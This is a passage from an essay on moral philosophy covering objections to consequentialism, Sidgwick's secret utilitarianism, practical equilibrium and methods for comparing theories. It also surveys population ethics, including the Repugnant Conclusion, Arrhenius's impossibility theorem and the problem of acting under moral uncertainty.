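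Vagueness is a worse fault when it prevents anyone from testing a theory. "Do what a good person would do" never conflicts with a moral judgement, because people can fill in whatever verdict they already accept. Ross's theory is vague about how much weight each duty has, but it can still be tested because it implies, for instance, that keeping a promise matters apart from its effects, which a critic can dispute.

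### Excessive demands

Under consequentialism, a family of theories that includes utilitarianism, people should always do whatever makes the outcome best. This is very demanding for the rich. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, noted that even if he gave away nine-tenths of his income, some of the remaining tenth would do more good if the very poor spent it.

J. L. Mackie called this kind of utilitarianism "the ethics of fantasy" because most people would seldom live up to it even if they accepted it. Parfit replied that this is a plausible objection if people invent morality, as Mackie thought. On several other views of what morality is, we can hope, but cannot assume, that the best theory is not unrealistically demanding.

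A separate objection is that consequentialism is unfair, since it requires so much of a few people only because most others give so little. Parfit considered the alternative that each person should give the amount that would be best if everyone gave it. For someone as rich as he was, that might be half or a quarter of their income. But he warned that on some versions of this view, people should ignore what others will actually do. In Nye's case of the two drowning children, someone who did only their fair share would let one of them drown.

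Consequentialists can also point out that we accept enormous demands in emergencies. People fighting a just war may have to risk their lives and leave their families for years. *Objections to Utilitarianism* argues that the stakes in ordinary life are just as high because there is so much preventable suffering. People who object that a theory is too demanding also tend to consider what the rich would lose under it and overlook what the poor would lose under a less demanding theory.

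Showing that an ethical theory demands a lot is not enough to refute it. The objection is stronger when it rests on a judgement about a particular case, such as that someone who has given away half their income is morally permitted to keep the rest. Critics can then weigh that judgement against the theory, bearing in mind that it benefits people with money.

### Theories that defeat themselves

Parfit called a theory indirectly self-defeating if people achieve its aims less well when they try to achieve them. He thought the outcome would probably be worse if everyone were a pure do-gooder, someone who always tries to do what is best for the world. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as those involved in loving particular people, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on them.

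Parfit denied that this refutes consequentialism. If pure do-gooders make the outcome worse, consequentialism implies that people should not become pure do-gooders. In one of his examples, Clare gives her child some benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. As a consequentialist, she believes this was wrong. But she would do more harm overall by ridding herself of her love for her child, so she does not blame herself. Parfit called this "blameless wrongdoing".

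Critics can object that Clare cannot avoid acting wrongly, because her love for her child will lead her to do some wrong acts, and it would also be wrong to get rid of that love. Parfit answered that she can always avoid acts that deserve blame, and that this is the most plausible part of the doctrine that people are obliged to do only what they can do.

Parfit also imagined that Satan knows which moral theory is best and makes belief in it have bad effects by the theory's own standards. If the theory forbids deceit, for example, its believers become more deceitful. These effects would be a reason to avoid believing the theory, but they would not make it false.

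It is more serious if people frustrate a theory's aims by following it successfully. Parfit argued that common-sense morality has this defect. Suppose two strangers, Ana and Tom, each have four children in mortal danger. They cannot communicate. Each can save either one of their own children or three of the other's. Assuming they never rescue the same child, these are the numbers of survivors:

| | Tom saves one of his own | Tom saves three of Ana's |
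|---|---|---|
| **Ana saves one of her own** | Ana's 1, Tom's 1 | Ana's 4, Tom's 0 |
| **Ana saves three of Tom's** | Ana's 0, Tom's 4 | Ana's 3, Tom's 3 |

One more of Ana's children survives if she saves her own, whatever Tom does, and the same is true for Tom. If both put their own children first, as common-sense morality requires, two children survive instead of six. Parents who overfish to feed their families face a similar problem. Each family eats slightly better by catching more, but all the children end up worse fed than if everyone had caught less.

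Parfit thought common-sense morality should change so that, in such cases, everyone should ideally do what is better for all their children. He pointed out that if Ana and Tom could communicate, then even under existing common-sense morality they should promise to save each other's children. He accepted that love might make it impossible for them to let one of their own children die.

A defender can reply that morality guides individuals, and that Ana and Tom each did the best they could for their own children. Anyone who thinks morality should tell us how we should all act will find this hard to accept. Even if Parfit is right, his argument supports only a limited revision, because parents may still favour their own children when doing so does not leave all their children worse off.

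### Keeping utilitarianism secret

Sidgwick accepted that it might be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly. If secrecy were perfect, a utilitarian might have to privately approve of the surgeon's killing and publicly condemn it. Sidgwick also thought that utilitarians should keep fairly quiet about the view that secrecy can make an act right. Bernard Williams called this "Government House" utilitarianism, comparing the enlightened few to colonial rulers.

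Sidgwick thought such cases were rare, and he contrasted lying with celibacy, either of which would be disastrous if everyone practised it. People can safely agree that anyone may stay celibate, because the desire to marry does not depend on thinking celibacy wrong, but if they agreed that anyone may lie whenever they like, the aversion to lying would fade. He added that these paradoxes would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians, where nobody could expect the others to act on different principles.

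Rawls held that a moral theory is acceptable only if everyone ought to accept it and acknowledge it publicly. Parfit thought this condition made sense if morality is a social product, but not if a moral theory can be straightforwardly true. In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick and argue that the possibility of a secret morality helps explain why we should accept consequentialism even if we disapprove of some of its implications.

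Parfit saw a practical danger in persuading everyone, including utilitarians, to believe something other than consequentialism. If the new beliefs later increased the risk of a nuclear war, nobody would remember why they had adopted them or see a reason to change them. He suggested that a few people should go on believing consequentialism and keep the evidence.

The need for secrecy makes utilitarians harder to trust, though it does not show that utilitarianism is false. If a utilitarian publicly insists that surgeons must never kill their patients, we cannot tell whether they believe it or merely think it useful to say so.

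### Practical equilibrium

In reflective equilibrium, a theory fits an intuition by implying that the intuition is true. Eggleston proposes a variant called practical equilibrium, in which a theory can also fit an intuition by "approving" of it, which means implying that it is good for the person to have the intuition, even if the intuition is false.

Utilitarianism, for instance, implies that it is sometimes right to punish an innocent person. But utilitarians can say, as Hare did, that it is good for people to think such punishment is never justified.

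Eggleston supports this by distinguishing two claims that people implicitly make about their intuitions: that they are true, and that it is good to have them. A theory can imply that an intuition is false but still good to have. For example, William Godwin thought he should save Archbishop Fénelon from death instead of his own father if he could save only one. But he said that if he saved his father, everyone would admit his heart was in the right place.

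Deontologists can use practical equilibrium too. Kamm takes more than 300 words to state one of her principles about harming people, and most people's intuitions are much simpler. Eggleston imagines a philosopher, Sam, who accepts Kamm's principles and adds a duty to cultivate whatever intuitions will make one's own wrongdoing least serious overall. If people would get muddled trying to apply the full principles, then on Sam's theory they should keep their simpler intuitions.

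But Sam has made the theory harmonise with intuitions it contradicts by adding one duty, and philosophers could add a similar duty to many other theories. Eggleston can fairly answer that this harmony is necessary but not sufficient, so people still need independent reasons to accept the theory. However, this means approval gives us little reason to think the theory true.

Eggleston is also concerned with whether we could live with people who accept the theory, and approval matters more to that question. Utilitarians who are horrified by punishing the innocent would probably be safe neighbours. This does not answer a critic who says that the surgeon acts wrongly, because the critic is objecting to the act, not to living with utilitarians.

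Practical equilibrium also allows a person to believe both that punishing the innocent is never justified and that it sometimes is. Eggleston points out that the person's beliefs were already inconsistent before they used the method. He leaves open which belief they should act on, which is the most important question for a utilitarian judge in one of the rare cases where the two conflict.

### The three-level method

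Bengson and colleagues offer a general procedure for building and comparing theories:

1. Accommodate the data, by making them likely to be true, and explain why they hold.
2. Defend and explain the theory's own claims, and make them fit with one another and with our best picture of the world, including science.
3. If rival theories do about equally well on the first two levels, prefer the one with more theoretical virtues. Simplicity may be one, if it contributes to understanding.

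Theorists may decline to meet any requirement at the first two levels, including the requirement to accommodate data, if they can adequately defend doing so. A theory that gives the right verdict for the wrong reason accommodates a datum without explaining it properly.

Philosophers who weigh a theory's strengths against its weaknesses can let simplicity make up for a failure to handle the data. Suppose they give utilitarianism 5 out of 10 for handling the data and 10 for simplicity, and Ross's theory 8 and 6. If they add the scores, utilitarianism wins by 15 to 14. On the three-level method, simplicity only breaks ties, so if the theories do equally well at the second level, Ross's theory wins because it handles the data better.

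In a comment on an essay by Bengson and colleagues that summarises the method, Graham Clay replied that this is a reason to weigh a theory's strengths and weaknesses in a particular way, not a reason to stop weighing them. Bengson answered that the usual approach allows some illegitimate trade-offs. Clay's point still seems right, since people could give simplicity very little weight. They will also have to weigh arguments to decide whether a utilitarian has *adequately* defended rejecting the verdict about the surgeon. Landes, reviewing *Philosophical Methodology*, the book that sets out the method, complains that the book has few detailed case studies and doesn't always make clear what philosophers should do differently.

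In another review of *Philosophical Methodology*, Stoljar (2025) suggests that the method may do no more than apply general principles of rationality, such as believing what the evidence supports. He argues that the order of the levels does not make the method distinctive, because Bengson and colleagues allow theorists to start on the second level before finishing the first.

Stoljar also criticises the method's goal, which is understanding. Bengson and colleagues define understanding as fully grasping a theory that is accurate, illuminating and orderly, among other things. Suppose Wittgenstein was right that nobody can construct an explanatory theory of mind and language. By this definition, he would not have understood them, even though he was right about them. The same would be true of a moral philosopher who correctly believed that no system of principles could explain which acts are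 right.

Stoljar's criticisms make the method look less original, but they don't undermine its rule about simplicity. However, a utilitarian who agrees with Sidgwick that common-sense rules need a rational basis could argue that unifying those rules is part of explaining them, and so belongs on the first level rather than among the tie-breakers.

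## When no theory can keep every judgement

If every possible theory conflicts with some firm moral judgement, such a conflict cannot be enough by itself to reject a theory. The clearest example is population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* set out the subject's main problems. Philosophers and economists have since proved that several sets of attractive judgements about populations are internally inconsistent.

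### The Repugnant Conclusion

On the Total View, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains in total. This implies that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have an excellent quality of life, a large enough population whose members' lives are barely worth living would be better. Parfit found this very hard to accept and called it the Repugnant Conclusion. In the larger population, the good things in people's lives only just outweigh the bad, or are all of poor quality. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) gives the example of working on an assembly line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

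Dagher (2025), in *My Current Solution to the Repugnant Conclusion*, says that avoiding this result is a problem for everyone, not just utilitarians. That seems right, because most deontologists also think it matters whether one outcome is better than another, even if other things matter too.

The best-known alternative is the Average View, on which an outcome is better the higher the average well-being of everyone who ever lives. It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion but has absurd implications of its own. Parfit imagined a hell in which most people's lives are much worse than nothing, and tyrants promise to make any new children suffer slightly less than their parents. On the Average View, people ought to have these children, because doing so would raise the average.

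Giving up the Total View is not enough to escape the Repugnant Conclusion, because there is an argument for it that does not assume that view. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, bases a version of Parfit's argument on three premises:

- **Benign addition.** If everyone who already exists becomes better off, and the only other change is that extra people exist with lives worth living, the outcome is better.
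- **Equalising.** If the same people exist in two outcomes, and one has more equal well-being, a higher total and a higher average, that one is better.
- **Transitivity.** If each outcome in a series is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first.

Suppose ten people have a well-being of 100, where 0 is the level at which life is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. We can then alternate between the first two premises:

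| Step | Population | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Add people | 10 at 101 and 10 at 57 | 1,580 | 79 |
| Equalise | 20 at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |
| Add people | 20 at 81 and 20 at 45 | 2,520 | 63 |
| Equalise | 40 at 64 | 2,560 | 64 |

Every step is an improvement according to the premises. Each round of adding and equalising doubles the population and lowers well-being by a fifth. After 20 rounds, about 10.5 million people have a well-being of about 1.2, and transitivity implies that this is better than the ten people at 100. Huemer gets the same result in a single round. He starts with a million people at 100, raises them to 101 while adding 99 million people at 1, and then puts all 100 million at 3.

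Critics usually reject benign addition. Huemer defends it by pointing out that everyone in the larger population has a self-interested reason to be glad of the change, because the original people are better off and the new people have lives worth living. Someone who thinks that merely possible people do not count should still approve, since the change benefits everyone who does count.

A critic can reply that if adding many mediocre lives makes the world worse, a small benefit to the original people might not make up for that. This reply is consistent, but the critic then has to explain how a change that is bad for nobody makes the world worse.

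### An impossibility theorem

Arrhenius showed that rejecting benign addition does not solve the problem. His theorem concerns theories that rank all possible populations by people's well-being alone. No such theory can meet all of these conditions:

- **Dominance.** If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- **Addition.** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are even worse off.
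- **Limited priority.** Adding enough people with excellent lives, plus one person whose life is slightly worse than nothing, is at least as good as adding the same number of people with lives barely worth living.
- **No Repugnant Conclusion.**
- **No Sadistic Conclusion.** It is never better to add people with bad lives than to add people with good lives, if nobody else is affected.
- **No Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion.** An unequal population is never better than an equal one of the same size with higher average well-being.

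To prove this, suppose some theory meets all six. Let levels 1 to 4 be levels at which life is barely worth living, with 4 the highest.

1. To avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the theory must treat some population with excellent lives as at least as good as any number of people at level 4. Call this population the elite.
2. Add to the elite a crowd at level 3 that is big enough to bring the average below 4. An equal population of the same size at level 4 is at least as good as this mixture, and the elite alone are at least as good as that equal population. So adding the crowd is no improvement.
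3. It follows from the addition condition that adding a smaller group at level 4 to the elite is at least as good as adding the crowd at level 3.
4. Suppose that everyone in the smaller group had an excellent life except for one person, whose life was slightly worse than nothing. If the group is large enough, limited priority implies that this is at least as good as having the whole group at level 4.
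5. To avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, replacing that one bad life with a huge crowd at level 1 must be at least as good again.
6. If this second crowd brings the average below 2, an equal population of the same size at level 2 is at least as good as the result.
7. So an equal population at level 2 is at least as good as the elite with the crowd at level 3. But we can choose the crowds so that these two populations are the same size. Everyone in the second is then better off than anyone in the first, so dominance implies that the second is better, which is a contradiction.

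Each of the familiar theories violates at least one condition:

| Theory | How it ranks populations | Condition violated |
|---|---|---|
| Total View | by total well-being | no Repugnant Conclusion |
| Average View | by average well-being | no Sadistic Conclusion |
| Critical-level view | by the total after subtracting a fixed amount for each life | no Sadistic Conclusion |
| Sider's principle | by a total in which, among good lives, the best count most | no Anti-Egalitarian Conclusion |
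| Maximin | by the well-being of the worst-off person | limited priority |

Suppose again that ten people are at 100. Adding ten more at 60 lowers the average to 80, while adding one person at −50 lowers it only to about 86. The Average View therefore implies that it is better to add the one person, whose life is much worse than nothing. If the critical level is 10, adding 100 people at 9 counts as a loss of 100, while adding one person at −50 counts as a loss of only 60, so the critical-level view also implies that adding the one person is better.

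Theodore Sider's principle avoids this, but it can prefer an outcome that is more unequal and has a lower total. Suppose it counts the well-being of the better-off of two people fully and multiplies the other's by 0.4. If both are at 10, the score is 14, but if one is at 11 and the other at 8, the score is 14.2. Sider himself rejected the principle because of how it distributes well-being.

*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) aims for a theory that avoids both conclusions and keeps the standard axioms of population economics. If Arrhenius's proof is correct, any theory that ranks all populations by well-being and avoids both conclusions must violate one of his other conditions. Such a theory could still be the best available if that condition is the easiest to give up.

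### The 2021 statement

Twenty-nine researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, published the joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* in *Utilitas* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They hold that implying the Repugnant Conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate. They also deny that the conflict among judgements is a reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. The statement does not endorse the conclusion or the Total View, and it leaves open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour.

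The signatories have different reasons, and some of them reject reasons that others give. One reason is that the intuition may be unreliable. People may imagine themselves living in each population and prefer the one where they would be happier. They are also bad at grasping huge numbers and at seeing how small amounts add up, and they may picture a life barely worth living as a bad life. These are plausible sources of error, but huge numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because many readers will probably still prefer ten people at 100 to a thousand people at 3, and those populations are not hard to picture.

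Another reason is that theories known for avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion imply something very similar. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows this for the Average View and several related theories. Suppose 1,000 people already exist, with an average well-being of 0. Adding ten people at 100 would raise the average to 0.99, but adding 2,000 people at 2 would raise it to 1.33. The Average View therefore implies that adding the 2,000 mediocre lives is better. This is a good reply to someone who prefers the Average View because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but a critic of both views can treat it as another objection to the Average View.

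Some signatories point out that the conclusion requires populations of unlimited size. A theory that implies the conclusion may agree with its rivals about every choice anyone will actually face. That agreement matters for policy, but an unrealistic case can still show that a theory is false, as critics of utilitarianism say about the surgeon. Others doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough to give the conclusion a definite meaning.

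The statement also cites a late change of mind by Parfit, who wrote in 2017 that it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible. But Zuber and colleagues acknowledge that he might not have signed the statement.

Agreement among 29 specialists does not make the conclusion seem less repugnant to people who find it so. The statement is also not a survey, so it does not show how many specialists would have refused to sign. By Sidgwick's fourth condition, people who find the conclusion obviously false should be less certain once they learn that competent judges disagree, but so should people who accept it, since many competent judges reject it. The statement's main claim is more modest and easier to defend. If every theory has some implication that seems terrible, we have to compare those implications before ruling a theory out.

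### Which judgement to give up

Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, says that choosing a theory in this field looks like choosing which intuition to give up. Huemer, who puts most trust in formal principles like transitivity, would give up the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion. He suggests that an intuition is a good candidate for revision if it conflicts with firm and widely shared intuitions, if some bias could explain it, and if several independent arguments count against it. It is also a better candidate if no satisfactory theory explains why it would be true, while a natural theory explains why it would be false. He thinks the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion meets all of these conditions.

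People who follow Huemer to the Total View must accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion as well as the Repugnant Conclusion. In this version, which Arrhenius (2011) discusses in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, the larger population also includes people whose lives are terrible. A million people at 100 have a total well-being of 100 million. If a million people are at −100 and 201 million are at 1, the total is 101 million, so the Total View prefers the second outcome. Huemer's explanations seem weaker here, because people can obviously object out of concern for the million who suffer. Someone could accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one by giving suffering extra weight. But Arrhenius proves that a condition only slightly stronger than avoiding the Very Repugnant Conclusion is inconsistent with four other plausible conditions.

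Others would give up the idea that greater numbers can always make up for a small loss of quality. On lexical views, enough excellent lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living. But a series of tiny drops in well-being can take us from excellent lives to lives barely worth living. If "better than" is transitive, then at some step no increase in numbers can make up for the drop. It is hard to see why any particular step should be so important.

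Knutsson denies that population ethics has no satisfactory theory. He traces the disagreement largely to differences in people's judgements. For example, Arrhenius's limited priority condition assumes that happiness for some people can make up for a bad life for someone else. Anyone who rejects that assumption can escape Arrhenius's theorem, but must then say that no number of excellent lives could make up for adding one life slightly worse than nothing.

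### Giving up the ranking

We could keep all the judgements about particular comparisons if "better than" were not transitive. Adding people would be an improvement, and so would equalising, but the final population could still be worse than the first.

Huemer argues against this. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, C is better than D, and D is better than A. Now compare having both A and C with having both B and D, assuming that none of them affects the value of the others. A is better than B, and C is better than D, so A and C together seem better. But B is better than C, and D is better than A, so B and D also seem better. The two pairs can't each be better than the other. Someone who thinks an outcome's value depends on what we compare it with could deny that we may compare the pairs one item at a time, though that makes it much harder to say how good anything is.

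Arrhenius adds that giving up transitivity does not remove the practical problem. He says theorists can restate his results, without assuming transitivity, as claims about what people ought to choose. The restated claims lead to a situation in which every available act is forbidden.

Another possibility is that some pairs of populations cannot be ranked, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Arrhenius's 2000 theorem assumes that all populations can be ranked, so this would block the proof. He doubts that it is a satisfactory solution, because if we can compare people's well-being and nothing else matters, it is unclear why we could not rank an excellent population against a mediocre one. The failure of ranking is easier to explain if something else, such as liberty, also matters and cannot be weighed exactly against well-being.

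The 2011 theorem does not assume a complete ranking. But its conditions require certain populations to be at least as good as others, and someone who believes in incomparability could instead accept only the weaker claim that they are not worse. Weakening the conditions in this way may give up less than any other way of avoiding a contradiction, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between two populations that cannot be ranked.

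A more drastic response is that there are no moral truths. Arrhenius suggests that if our considered moral beliefs are inconsistent, and justification requires consistency, we may have to conclude that no moral theory can be justified. This does not follow. The theorem shows that at least one of the beliefs is false, but a theory that rejects one of them can be consistent.

We also don't have to become very unsure of each belief. As with the claims about the two children, our doubts must add up to at least 1, but if we divide them equally among six conditions, we can still have a credence of about 0.83 in each. Conflict among our beliefs about a difficult subject is weak evidence that the subject has no truths, though someone might reject moral truth for other reasons.

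### Spreading credence over several theories

People who can't decide which judgement to give up may still have to act. Governments setting climate policy, for example, make decisions that affect how many people will exist. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that we should treat uncertainty about ethics much as we treat uncertainty about facts. On their view, we should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness. To calculate this for an option, we multiply its choiceworthiness according to each moral theory (how strongly the theory favours it) by our credence in that theory, and add up the results.

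A simpler rule is to follow whichever theory we think most likely. MacAskill and colleagues object that this makes our choices depend on how we count theories. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under the rule, she should kill the one. She then learns that utilitarianism has two slightly different versions, and gives each a credence of 0.3. Both versions still favour the killing, but the theory that forbids it is now the one she thinks most likely, so under the rule she should not kill. It is hard to believe that a distinction with no bearing on the case should reverse her decision.

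In *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, Greaves and Ord give an example in which someone has a credence of 0.5 in each of the Total View and the Average View. Option A results in four people at welfare level 50, and option B in sixteen people at welfare level 25.

| | Total View | Average View | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 200 | 50 | 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 50 = 125 |
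| Option B | 400 | 25 | 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 25 = 212.5 |

B scores higher overall, but only because the calculation treats one unit of total well-being as equal to one unit of average well-being. Neither theory includes a way to convert its units into the other's. We could represent the Average View equally well by scoring A at 50 million and B at 25 million, and A would then score much higher overall.

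One proposal is to match the theories' scales in cases where the theories agree. The Total View and the Average View agree about how to compare changes when the number of people is fixed, but the result depends on which number we choose. To match them for a population of four, we multiply the Average View's scores by 4, giving A 200 and B 100. The expected values are then 200 for A and 250 for B. If we match them for a population of sixteen, we multiply by 16, and the expected values are 500 for A and 400 for B. Other proposals compare theories by the structure of their scales. Some philosophers think that no such comparison is possible. If they are right, we cannot calculate expected choiceworthiness at all.

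Even if we settle on a scale, a theory that we think very unlikely can determine what we should do. In the example, the Average View always sees a difference of 25 between the options, however many people there are, but the difference on the Total View grows with the population. If we use the original scale and make both populations larger, the Total View needs less and less credence for B to win:

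| People in A | People in B | Credence in the Total View above which B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 11% |
| 40 | 160 | 1.2% |
| 4,000 | 16,000 | 0.012% |
| 4 billion | 16 billion | about 1 in 8 billion |

Changing the scale by a fixed amount would alter these figures, but B would still win once the populations were large enough. Greaves and Ord show that the same happens with a wide range of rival theories, though a critical-level view sometimes wins instead. They think it may well happen in real decisions, such as whether to accept a higher risk of human extinction to benefit people alive now.

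As a result, someone who is almost certain that the Repugnant Conclusion is false may still have to act as if something very like it were true. Greaves and Ord recognise that some readers will take this as a reason to reject the method, and they partly sympathise.

Rejecting the method for this reason means testing it against the intuition that a tiny credence should not settle such an important choice. MacAskill and colleagues can hardly object, since they use intuitions about cases themselves. Besides Sophie, they discuss Susan, who knows one option is slightly wrong and thinks each of the others has an even chance of being right or deeply wrong. They think she should choose the slightly wrong option, which suggests that the seriousness of a possible wrong matters as well as its probability. Judgements about Susan may be more secure than judgements about billions of barely worthwhile lives.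 But a method that handles her case well can still go wrong when one theory's stakes grow without limit. Anyone who rejects it for that reason needs another rule that leads to sensible choices for both Susan and Sophie.
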